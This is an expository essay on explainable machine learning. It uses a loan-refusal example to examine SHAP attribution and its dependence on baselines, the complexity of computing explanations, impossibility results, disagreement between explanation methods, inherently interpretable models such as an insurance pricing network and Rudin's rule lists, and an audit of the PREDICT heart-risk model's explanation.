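People who want to know how much each fact mattered use *attribution*. The best-known version comes from a 1953 solution by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley to a problem in game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP. Imagine revealing the applicant's facts one at a time. Each fact gets the credit for the change in the expected output when it is revealed, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

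φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the facts in S are known.

Let the output be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, and suppose that all eight combinations of A, B and C are equally common. The lender refuses the four profiles with a default and one of the others, so v is 5/8 when nothing is known. It rises to 1 once A is known. If only B is known, or only C, it is 3/4, and if both are known it is 1. The six orders then give these credits:

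| Order of revealing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| C, A, B | 2/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| **Average** | **5/24** | **2/24** | **2/24** |

The averages add up to 9/24, or 3/8, which is the difference between the refusal (1) and the starting point (5/8).

Lundberg and Lee justify this method with three axioms. *Local accuracy* requires the scores and the starting value to add up to the model's output. *Missingness* requires a feature that is absent from the input to score zero. *Consistency* requires that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, the feature's score does not fall. They show that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy all three.

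This result holds only once somebody has chosen v. The axioms determine how to average the credits, but not how to treat facts not yet revealed. Instead of averaging over eight profiles, an analyst could compare the applicant with one reference applicant who has no default, low debt and a good income. Then v starts at 0. Revealing A changes acceptance to refusal unless B and C are both already known, so A gets full credit in four of the six orders. In the other two, the credit goes to whichever of B and C comes second. The Shapley values are now 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

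Suppose a regulator defines a key factor as one that carries at least 20% of the total. With eight equally likely profiles, B and C each carry 2/9, or 22%, and count as key factors. Against the reference applicant, they each carry 17% and do not count, even though the lender, the applicant and the decision are the same.

Choosing a realistic population doesn't define the key factors exactly either. Suppose that half of applicants have a default and that, independently, half have both high debt and low income while the rest have neither. When only an applicant's high debt is known, the analyst can draw income from all applicants, as if it were unrelated to debt, or only from those with high debt, all of whom have low incomes.

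| What the analyst assumes about unrevealed facts | A | B | C | Key factors at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equally likely profiles | 56% | 22% | 22% | A, B, C |
| One reference applicant with none of the three | 67% | 17% | 17% | A |
| Linked debt and income, C drawn from everyone | 67% | 17% | 17% | A |
| Linked debt and income, C drawn from people with the same debt | 33% | 33% | 33% | A, B, C |

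Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values the second way, but they let an analyst simplify the computation by assuming that features are independent, which gives the first definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two definitions agree in general only when the features really are independent.

The scores also depend on how the lender arranges its data. Listed separately, debt and income together get 1/3 when measured against the reference applicant. If the lender merged them into a single "unaffordable" flag without changing any decision, the flag and the default would get 1/2 each.

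Marques-Silva and Huang have a more basic objection. Shapley values can give a score to a feature that appears in no sufficient reason, and can even rank it above one that does. Suppose another lender refuses anyone with a recent default and anyone without a guarantor. An applicant has both a default and a guarantor, so the only sufficient reason for her refusal is the default. But if the four possible profiles are equally common, the guarantor has a Shapley value of −1/8, because knowing about it before the default lowers the expected chance of refusal. Marques-Silva and Huang call such scores misleading, and they are for a reader who wants to know what guaranteed the refusal. Still, −1/8 correctly measures an average effect, since having a guarantor lowers the chance of refusal across this lender's applicants.

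### How hard the answers are to compute

With three yes/no features, a person can check all eight profiles. Thirty features produce more than a billion profiles, so exact definitions are useful only if a program can find the answers without trying every one.

This is easy on a scorecard. The borrower from the first section had 16 points, and the lender reviews anyone with 10 or more. Her late payment (9 points) and her balance (6) would still leave her with 12 if everything else about her were as favourable as possible, so these two facts are a sufficient reason for the review. Her late payment, age, many credit lines and lack of a real-estate loan are another sufficient reason, because together they give exactly 10 points even with a zero balance. The late payment is part of both reasons, but her credit lines are part of only the second.

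*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how hard such questions are for three kinds of model with yes/no inputs. "Polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which computer scientists treat as manageable. Nobody knows a polynomial method for the other entries, and most experts believe none exists.

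| Question about one decision | Linear models | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k facts reverse it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do any k facts, or fewer, guarantee it? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some facts fixed, how many profiles does the model accept? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

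For a linear model, a program can find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the facts by how strongly they support the decision and taking them from the top until they guarantee it. This doesn't work for decision trees, where the importance of one fact depends on the others. For neural networks, people believe that finding a smallest sufficient reason would be hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

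Finding the smallest reason is harder than finding one from which no fact can be removed. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) describes a quick method for the easier task on trees, which starts with all the facts and drops any that the guarantee doesn't need. For our applicant, a program that tries to drop A first will end with {B, C}, while one that tries C first will end with {A}. Both answers are correct, so the reason she hears depends on the programmer's arbitrary choice of order. The same paper discusses a looser definition, which requires only that the facts determine the output with high probability. With eight equally likely profiles and a threshold of 75%, high debt alone would be enough.

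Barceló and colleagues propose using these results to compare kinds of model, counting one kind as more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. Linear models and trees both rank above neural networks on most of the questions, as many people would expect, but which of the two ranks higher depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, and the results don't show whether a person could follow the answer. The results also concern the worst case, so the questions may be much easier to answer for a particular network than the table suggests.

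Some other hardness results depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The results in the table still hold because NP-completeness does not depend on that hypothesis. A problem is NP-complete if it is in the class NP and a polynomial method for it would give one for every problem in the class. Whether such a method exists is still an open question. But any argument that relied on the hypothesis to show that finding an explanation must take exponential time has lost its support.

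### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even a perfectly computed attribution may not contain the answer its reader wants. An applicant who sees a positive score for income may assume that changing her income in a particular direction would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when features do not interact, each one gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, satisfy both conditions.

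To see how this goes wrong, suppose two lenders compute a refusal score from income alone. Both give 0.5 to someone who earns £30,000 and average 0.4 over the population. Near £30,000, one lender's score falls as income rises, while the other's increases. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for both lenders, so nobody can tell from it whether a small raise would help.

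Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many features. For any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant, one model can show the first and another the second, with the same attribution for both. A user might try to tell the two kinds apart with a test that uses only the attribution. If the test's success rate on each kind is measured on the model where it does worst, the two rates add up to at most 100%, which is no better than a coin flip.

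The theorem requires inputs that are continuous, or at least take more than a few values, and a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also requires a family of possible models rich enough to combine any local behaviour with bends elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods recover their behaviour correctly. The theorem also does not cover the lending example, because its features are yes/no.

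The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. The tasks included telling whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input did much better on some of the table datasets, but no method did well on the images. These results are stronger evidence than the theorem against using SHAP for these tasks, though they don't show that SHAP is bad at other tasks.

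People do use it for such tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but the values don't guarantee it.

Their remedy is to state the question exactly and then run the model many times to answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%, and knows a limit on how steeply the output can change. With about 20,000 runs, the user would detect such a sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for ten pixels of a watermark but not for a whole photograph.

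*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features. It also has a positive result for methods that score groups instead of single features. The lending example suggests why groups can help. Debt and income score 1/6 each against the reference applicant, so a reader who adds the scores would predict 1/3 for somebody with both and no default. The lender would refuse that person outright, because debt and income count only when they occur together.

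### When methods disagree

People who want an attribution can choose from many methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They called it a disagreement when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since they knew that the methods use different scales. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

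Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, they compared each method's 11 highest-ranked words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were in the same position on both lists. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both score whole regions, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. So how much the methods disagree depends heavily on the data and on what counts as a feature.

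They also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them from universities, and asked which they would rely on. When one of the explanations came from the version of SHAP, people chose it two-thirds of the time. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory behind it, it was newer, its explanation matched their intuition, or they always used it for data in tables. Matching intuition is a poor test, because an explanation is most valuable when a model does something unexpected.

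The best-known figure from this research is that 86% of practitioners either resolve disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them. That is 12 of the 14 people who said they had run into the problem in their own work. The finding is believable, but the sample is far too small for a precise percentage.

Later work has found more sources of disagreement. According to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), changing the settings of a single method can produce disagreement, and methods that agree can all be wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods hide features and how they divide up the effects of features that act together. It then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) had earlier proposed training the model itself so that different methods agree about it.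 This might make the model simpler and its explanations more reliable, or it might just hide disagreement that would have been a useful warning.

Even with the same explanation method, the key factors can depend on the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to pairs of models that had made the same prediction about the same case. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three top features, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. In one comparison on census data, sex could be among the top features for one model but not the other, so a fairness audit might flag only one of them. Both explanations may be accurate, since two models, like two loan officers, can refuse the same applicant for different reasons. But an attribution describes only how one model reached its prediction, so a lender that replaces its model may have to give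 different reasons for the same refusal.

### Letting the purpose choose the definition

Defenders of these methods reply that much of the disagreement is harmless because the methods compute different things. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. The analyst has to choose what an absent feature means, what to compare the input with, and several other settings. They recommend reporting these choices along with the scores, as scientists report how they took a measurement.

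On this view, the stated purpose of an explanation determines which definition to use. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs counterfactuals that change only things she can change. An auditor checking whether the refusal followed the lender's policy needs sufficient reasons. A manager who asks why this applicant's score is so much worse than a typical customer's can use Shapley values, with typical customers as the baseline.

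Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, accept the general idea but are more critical of attribution. They compare an explanation to a statistic such as an average, because both compress something complicated into a few numbers. A statistic is useful only if people know which question it answers. Counterfactuals meet this condition, because they answer "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Attributions are supposed to answer "Which features are important?", but the methods give such different results that they cannot all be making the same idea precise. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where several mathematicians proposed definitions that looked very different but turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they had captured the informal idea.

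In the lending example, the value 5/24 has an exact definition. It is the average amount by which learning of the default raises the expected chance of refusal when the applicant's facts are revealed in random order. Reporting the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey want, makes that definition clear. But hardly any applicant or regulator has asked for this quantity, and a reader who sees only "default: 56%" will probably think it measures something else.

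Some disagreements are also errors. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest factors in a model whose true importances were known, which is wrong whatever the explanation is meant to be used for.

A purpose may also leave open choices that change the result. "Tell applicants what they can change" doesn't specify whether £3,000 less debt is a smaller change than £4,000 more income, and "Compare her with typical customers" doesn't specify whether to treat debt and income as independent. If the lender may make these choices after seeing the results, it can pick a baseline that keeps an embarrassing factor below 20%. For the 20% rule to constrain lenders, the regulator has to set the baseline, the treatment of linked features and the grouping of features in advance.

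The regulator could instead drop the percentage and require the lender to disclose every sufficient reason. For our applicant, that would take two short lines, and neither would depend on a baseline. But Darwiche and Hirth warn that some decisions have very many sufficient reasons, and for a neural network even checking one can be intractable. She would then have to accept an incomplete list, or allow only models for which a program can produce a complete one.

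## Can a program be made to learn only models that people can follow?

A regulator who allows only models that a program can fully explain is restricting what a lender's software may learn. She could also restrict it to models that particular people can follow. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, write this as a training problem:

minimise over θ: L(f(z; θ), y), such that f is "interpretable" for h

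Here z is the input, y is the right answer, L is the error and θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. Unlike the training formula in the first section, this formula includes h, the person or group who must understand the model f. Somebody still has to replace the word in quotation marks with conditions a computer can test.

### What replaces the word

For records in a table, such as loan files, the usual replacement is a cap on the number of rules, leaves or features. Rudin and colleagues justify this with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Another option is to require *monotonic* effects, which go in only one direction, so that predicted risk, for example, never falls as missed payments rise. An *additive* model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a reader can study one feature at a time.

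Rudin and colleagues think trying to list every such constraint would be futile, because the right ones depend on the field. A limit on the number of inputs suits a loan model, but few people would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

Constraints also make training harder. Finding the best decision tree is an NP-complete problem, so most programs since the 1980s have built trees one split at a time, without going back to fix bad ones. On a standard test dataset called Monk 2, one such program from 1984 produced a tree with 16 leaves that got 69% of new cases right. GOSDT, a newer program that finds the best balance between errors and leaves, produced a tree with nine leaves that got 73% right. So when a small tree performs badly, the cause may be a poor search rather than the limit on size.

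### An insurance model with six requirements

In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, the actuarial researchers Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) define an interpretable pricing model as one that meets requirements specific to the industry, which make cause and effect within the model transparent and easy to understand. They chose six requirements, drawing on older pricing models that actuaries already consider interpretable.

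| Requirement | How the model meets it |
|---|---|
| Show each feature's effect exactly | Each feature has its own small neural network, and a line chart shows everything that network does |
| Show which features interact, and how | Each chosen pair has its own network and a heatmap; larger groups are not allowed |
| Rank the features by importance | A program measures how much each network's output varies |
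| Use few features | The researchers select features and pairs before the final training |
| Keep known effects monotonic | A grid of values replaces the network, and no value may be lower than the one before |
| Keep effects smooth | Training includes a penalty for bends in the curve |

Leaving out some weights, the model for motor insurance is

log(expected claims) = β + Σ sᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ hⱼₖ(Xⱼ, Xₖ) + log(time insured)

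where β is a constant, each s is the curve for one feature and each h is the surface for a pair. Since the sum is a logarithm, each contribution multiplies the expected number of claims. A contribution of 0.3, for example, raises it by 35%. Nobody has to work out what the weights inside the networks mean, because the charts show the networks' whole effect.

To guarantee monotonicity, the program moves the grid values to the nearest ones in the right order after each training step, so the finished curve cannot dip. It only encourages smoothness, using a penalty that adds up |s(xᵢ₊₁) − 2s(xᵢ) + s(xᵢ₋₁)| over evenly spaced points. This sum is zero for a straight line and large at a kink. On noisy artificial data the curves came out too jagged, and on cleaner data they were too smooth and missed some real turning points.

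Laub and colleagues then tested the model on records of 163,212 Belgian motor policies. They kept seven of the 11 features and five pairs, so twelve charts contain the whole model. These are its errors on policies it had not seen, in hundredths, where lower is better:

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model (the actuarial standard) | 38.03 | 36.86 | 21.77 |
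| Boosted trees | 37.98 | 37.06 | 22.44 |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.95 | 36.81 | 21.72 |
| Laub and colleagues' model | 37.88 | 36.79 | 21.57 |

Their model is the best on all three measures, but it beats the ordinary neural network by less than 1% on each, on a single split of the data. The old linear model is also within 1% of the best result. On these records, the insurer would lose very little by choosing either of the models that people can read.

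The linear model did worse on the artificial data, where the true effects curved sharply and some features interacted. In the low-noise version, its mean absolute error was 1,097, compared with 699 for Laub and colleagues' model and 665 for boosted trees. Their model beat the boosted trees on the other two measures. But Laub and colleagues had generated the data using only effects of single features and pairs, which is the form their model assumes. They did not test how much accuracy the model would lose if three features mattered jointly.

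They left the number of features and pairs to judgement, and they count a model as interpretable once it meets all the requirements. They measured the model's accuracy but not how well people can read its charts, and reading them may be harder than it looks. Once the model included pairs, the chart for latitude alone showed little effect, because much of the effect had moved to the heatmap for latitude and longitude together. Someone who looked only at the latitude chart might conclude that living further north hardly matters.

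### Rudin's case against black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should build interpretable models from the start. She calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which is the usual argument for black boxes. She observes that a well-known diagram of this trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, has no data behind it and no units on its axes.

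Her best-known evidence is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, the secret commercial score, which can require more than 130 inputs. Rudin also cites a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. The black boxes were no more accurate on the contest's data than interpretable models, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

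Interpretability can improve accuracy over the course of a project. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any one version of the data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

Rudin explains these results with the idea of a *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose error is close to the lowest achievable. When data is limited, many quite different models often fit it about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a theory that still needs support, and it does not guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular dataset.

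Complicated models have other drawbacks. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 5% of forms with five. Judges also have to combine a score with what they know about the case. COMPAS scores don't take into account the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects many judges don't know this, though they could see it at once if they had the rules in front of them.

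Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would cost much less to enforce and would produce the evidence the argument depends on.

The COMPAS comparison supports Rudin's case less than it seems. She says that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it may be a black box only because it is secret. A three-rule model that matches it shows that courts don't need a secret score with 130 inputs, but doesn't show that three rules can match the best complex model. She cites better evidence from studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

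Rudin's strongest examples also all use tables of meaningful features. Neural networks have a clear advantage on images, sound and text. For images, she recommends partly interpretable networks, such as a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches of its training photographs and adds up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the networks it was built from. A person can see that the classifier matched the head in the photograph to a sparrow's head, but not how it measured the similarity.

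Rudin and colleagues accept that limiting a model's size almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, especially when the model is very small. They can still deny a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because they don't equate interpretability with size. But this makes their claim hard to test, because whenever a small model does badly, someone defending the claim can say that a somewhat larger one would also have been interpretable. Only a constraint fixed in advance, like the insurance list, lets anyone measure how much accuracy is lost. Whether that loss is acceptable is a separate question about thresholds.

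### Deriving the constraints from a user

Barbiero and colleagues want to derive constraints from a description of the user instead of listing them separately for each trade. Their user has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how strongly each concept applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable for this user if it satisfies three premises, and they turn each premise into a measurement.

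*Concept alignment* means that each word has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. If the user thinks one apple is larger than another, the model must give the first a higher score for size. Only the order of the scores matters, so the model can use any scale. The measurement penalises every pair of objects that the user ranks one way and the model does not.

*Concept-prediction dependency* means that the output can change only if a concept changes. If turning an apple upside down leaves its size and roundness the same, the prediction must stay the same too. A program finds the directions in which small changes to the input alter the output, and checks whether they lie among the directions that alter the concepts:

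violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀ Q_f‖² / rank(∇f)

The columns of Q_c are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions affecting the concepts, and the columns of Q_f do the same for the output. The rank is the number of independent directions that affect the output. Suppose the input consists of two numbers, size and colour, and size is the only concept. The score is then 0 for a model that uses only size, 1 for a model that uses only colour, and 1/2 for a model that adds the two.

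*Hypothesis space alignment* means that the model combines concepts only in ways the user can reason about. If the user can reason about straight lines, the program can check whether the model's output at any point c equals the average of its outputs at c + δ and c − δ, as it would for a straight line, and use the size of any difference as a penalty. For the curve c², the average is c² + δ², so the difference is δ².

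Engineers can add the three measurements to the training objective, but then the premises hold only approximately, and perhaps only for inputs like those in the training data. They can instead build the premises into the model's structure. If the model computes scores for the concepts and passes only those scores to a linear formula, dependency and linearity hold for every input. Alignment is harder to guarantee, and in the concept-based models that Barbiero and colleagues survey, training at best encourages it.

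### Whether the trade-off is an artefact

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their own theory shows why one would expect a trade-off:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

The three quantities are the amounts of information about the right answer Y in the prediction Ŷ, in the concepts C and in the full input Z. A model loses nothing only if the vocabulary captures everything relevant and the permitted formula can use all of it. To recover what is lost, they add a *residual*, a component r that sees the whole input:

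f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

The concept part, F, is trained on its own errors so that the residual cannot do what F is meant to do. The full model is also trained to respond to a change in a concept as F alone would.

They tested this on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as unsure. The model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model.

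Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the paper's own design had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models. It also had more parameters than the ordinary model, 6.0 million compared with 4.2 million. Switching off its residual raised its perplexity back to about the level of the concept-only model.

The design did preserve much of the user's control. Changing a concept had about two-thirds of the effect on the next token that it had in the concept-only model, compared with about a third when the residual was unrestricted.

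These results do not show that the trade-off is an artefact. In the full model, a change to the input that affects no concept can still change the next token through the residual, which violates the dependency premise. Barbiero and colleagues count the design as satisfying the premise because the concept part remains intact and separable. But that part has the high perplexity, and the accuracy comes from the residual, which nobody can follow. A lender could do the same by adding a neural network's adjustment to its scorecard. If two borrowers both had 16 points on the card and the network subtracted seven from only one of them, the lender could explain the 16 points but not why it flagged only that borrower.

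A larger model has a similar problem with the number of concepts. Steerling-8B, a language model built around concepts, has about 33,000 labelled ones, and Barbiero and colleagues found that its next-token predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of them. They consider even 500 too many for a person to inspect, but the predictions got worse when they kept only the 16 most active concepts.

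Somebody also has to choose the user, the vocabulary and the bounds. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry. In their language-model experiments, software extracted the concepts automatically, so no reader supplied the vocabulary.

Automatic labels can be unreliable even for simple concepts. Barbiero and colleagues asked three models that process both images and text to rank pictures by how red they were. The models disagreed in most cases and often got the order wrong, and two sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped sides. The researchers completely corrected one model's ranking by comparing each picture with examples in a known order. People can easily agree on how to order examples by redness, but a lender and a debt charity might rank the same customers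 differently by how financially vulnerable they are.

### Good scores without understanding

A training program searches many models and keeps the one with the best score. If the score includes a proxy for understanding, such as the number of rules, the program may find a model that does well on the proxy but is no easier to understand.

The language models above are an example. Barbiero and colleagues say that no human could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions. Yet their constraint on reasoning was that the formula be linear, and a weighted sum of 623 concepts meets it. A cap on the number of concepts would fix this but create another problem. Suppose a lender lets its training program choose only three of thousands of ready-made ratios. The program will favour ratios that contain the most information, such as credit use squared, times open accounts, divided by age. Loan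 officers won't know what any of the three lines on the card means.

Barbiero and colleagues measured a different failure in a small artificial experiment. They trained a network to reproduce the scores that a simulated person had given to objects. It had the lowest average error of the three models they compared, but it also reversed the person's ranking most often. This can happen because a small error is enough to swap two close scores. If someone rates three apples 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90 for size, a model that outputs 0.52, 0.50 and 0.90 has a very small average error but puts the first two apples in the wrong order.

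A shorter model can also be harder to follow than a longer one. Rudin and colleagues suggest that a lender might do better with several small models, such as one for length of credit and one for past defaults, and a final step that combines their results. This design has more parts than a single short formula, but each part covers something a loan officer already considers.

They expect the first version of the constraint to be wrong, so they generate many models that satisfy it, ask experts in the field to choose between them, and use the experts' reasons to improve the constraint. Loan officers who rejected the three-line card could ask for a ban on any feature they can't explain to a customer. This works best when many models are about equally accurate, because the experts can then choose between them without losing much accuracy. But experts may prefer models that confirm what they already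 believe.

Barbiero and colleagues would use programs to check the formal properties and studies with people to check the choices that depend on the user. A regulator could go further and keep the final test out of training. It could let the lender use any proxy while building the model, then require a trial with loan officers before release.

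## Can one test whether an explanation is true to the model and complete?

A trial with loan officers can show whether they understand an explanation of a model, but not whether the explanation is true or leaves out something important. Officers who have only the explanation would not notice such errors or omissions. Someone has to compare the explanation with the model itself to find them.

### An explanation for every part

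In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test of whether people can explain a whole model, not just one of its decisions. They criticize the usual standard, "we know it when we see it", because nobody can audit it.

They represent the model as a graph. Each node is an input, a calculation or an output, and the arrows show which results feed into which calculations. The person explaining the model divides the graph into pieces and writes an *annotation* for each one, which claims what the piece does, in words people can understand, and gives evidence for the claim. For example, if a piece calculates 0.02 × (age − 50)², the claim might be that this part of the risk is lowest at age 50, and the evidence could be a line of calculus. If the mathematics is too hard, the evidence can come from an experiment, such as switching the piece off. The intended audience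 has to accept the type of evidence, but not everyone has to follow it, since a patient may need only the claim even if a statistician can check the proof.

An explanation must cover how the pieces combine as well as what each one does. If one piece calculates a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure, the reader also needs to know whether the model adds the two or multiplies them. Further annotations therefore explain how pieces combine into groups and how the groups combine into the whole model. *Structural coverage* is complete when the annotated pieces include every node, and *compositional coverage* is complete when every combination also has an annotation. Merry and colleagues call a model inherently explainable if someone can give an explanation with both kinds of coverage.

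They warn against settling for a percentage. Suppose an input feeds two intermediate nodes, which both feed the output, and someone explains only one of the two routes. Under their counting rule, that explanation covers two of the four nodes, or 50%. The figure would be the same even if the unexplained route determined nearly every decision.

### Applying the test

A regression with five variables passes easily. Each variable gets an annotation of the form "each extra unit adds this much", and a sixth annotation is "the model sums the five contributions".

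A regression with 10,000 variables can have an account of the same kind, with 10,000 short claims and a statement that the contributions add up. Merry and colleagues concede that this account meets their formal conditions, but say it would explain nothing to most audiences. They suggest sorting the variables into meaningful groups, such as demographics and laboratory results. They conclude that compositional coverage fails if the variables have no such groups.

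The large regression meets the paper's formal definition, because "all 10,000 contributions add up" is a true and complete statement of how its parts combine. It fails a separate requirement, that the audience can understand the account and use it for its purpose. The paper leaves each audience to decide what "understandable" means.

The same thing happens with their example of a black box, a network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which makes 336 connections. Merry and colleagues argue that nobody could find meaningful pieces in it, because there are 2³³⁶ possible sets of connections, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. But a regression with 336 variables also has 336 connections, and so just as many possible sets, yet it is trivial to divide into pieces. Someone could also annotate the network one unit at a time, with claims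 such as "this unit multiplies its four inputs by these weights, adds them up and passes on the result if it is positive". Each claim would be comprehensible and true, and with a description of how the layers connect, the claims would cover the whole network. The account would be useless, but only for the same informal reason as before.

The paper also gives two versions of the criterion. In one place it says that meeting the conditions is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be explainable. But its formal definition uses "if and only if", so a model that fails the conditions is not explainable. Under the first version, a regulator can approve a model that passes but has no grounds to call a failing one unexplainable. Yet under the procedure that Merry and colleagues sketch, regulators would reject failing models or limit them to research.

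### A heart-risk model explained in full

Their main case is PREDICT, which estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. About a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use it. It has 12 predictors and three interactions, which let one predictor change the effect of another. The formula is

risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

where η is the sum of the patient's contributions and S is the chance that a reference patient has no such event. For women S is 0.9832, so a woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol with no other risk factors has a risk of 1.7%. Smoking multiplies her *hazard*, the rate at which events occur, by 1.86. This raises her risk to 3.1%.

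Merry and colleagues wrote an annotation for each predictor. Four more annotations group the predictors into demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and illnesses, and treatment, and a last one gives η as the sum of the four groups' contributions. The interactions fit awkwardly into this scheme. For example, diabetes matters less at older ages, but age and diabetes are in different groups. The paper puts this interaction in the annotation for diabetes, which is mathematically legitimate, but a reader who saw only the top-level annotation could wrongly conclude that diabetes has the same effect at every age.

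The account also contains mistakes. It puts ex-smokers' risk 15–25% above that of people who never smoked, but the evidence printed below that claim gives 9% for women and 8% for men. It also states that diabetes roughly doubles the hazard at age 40. With the coefficients it prints for women, whose average age was 56.1, the correct multiple is exp(0.544 + 0.0223 × 16.1), or about 2.5. The case study therefore breaks the paper's rule that every annotation must be valid. The mistakes are easy to correct and don't show that PREDICT is unexplainable. One merit of the format is that it puts the evidence next to the claim, so a reader can find such errors with a calculator.

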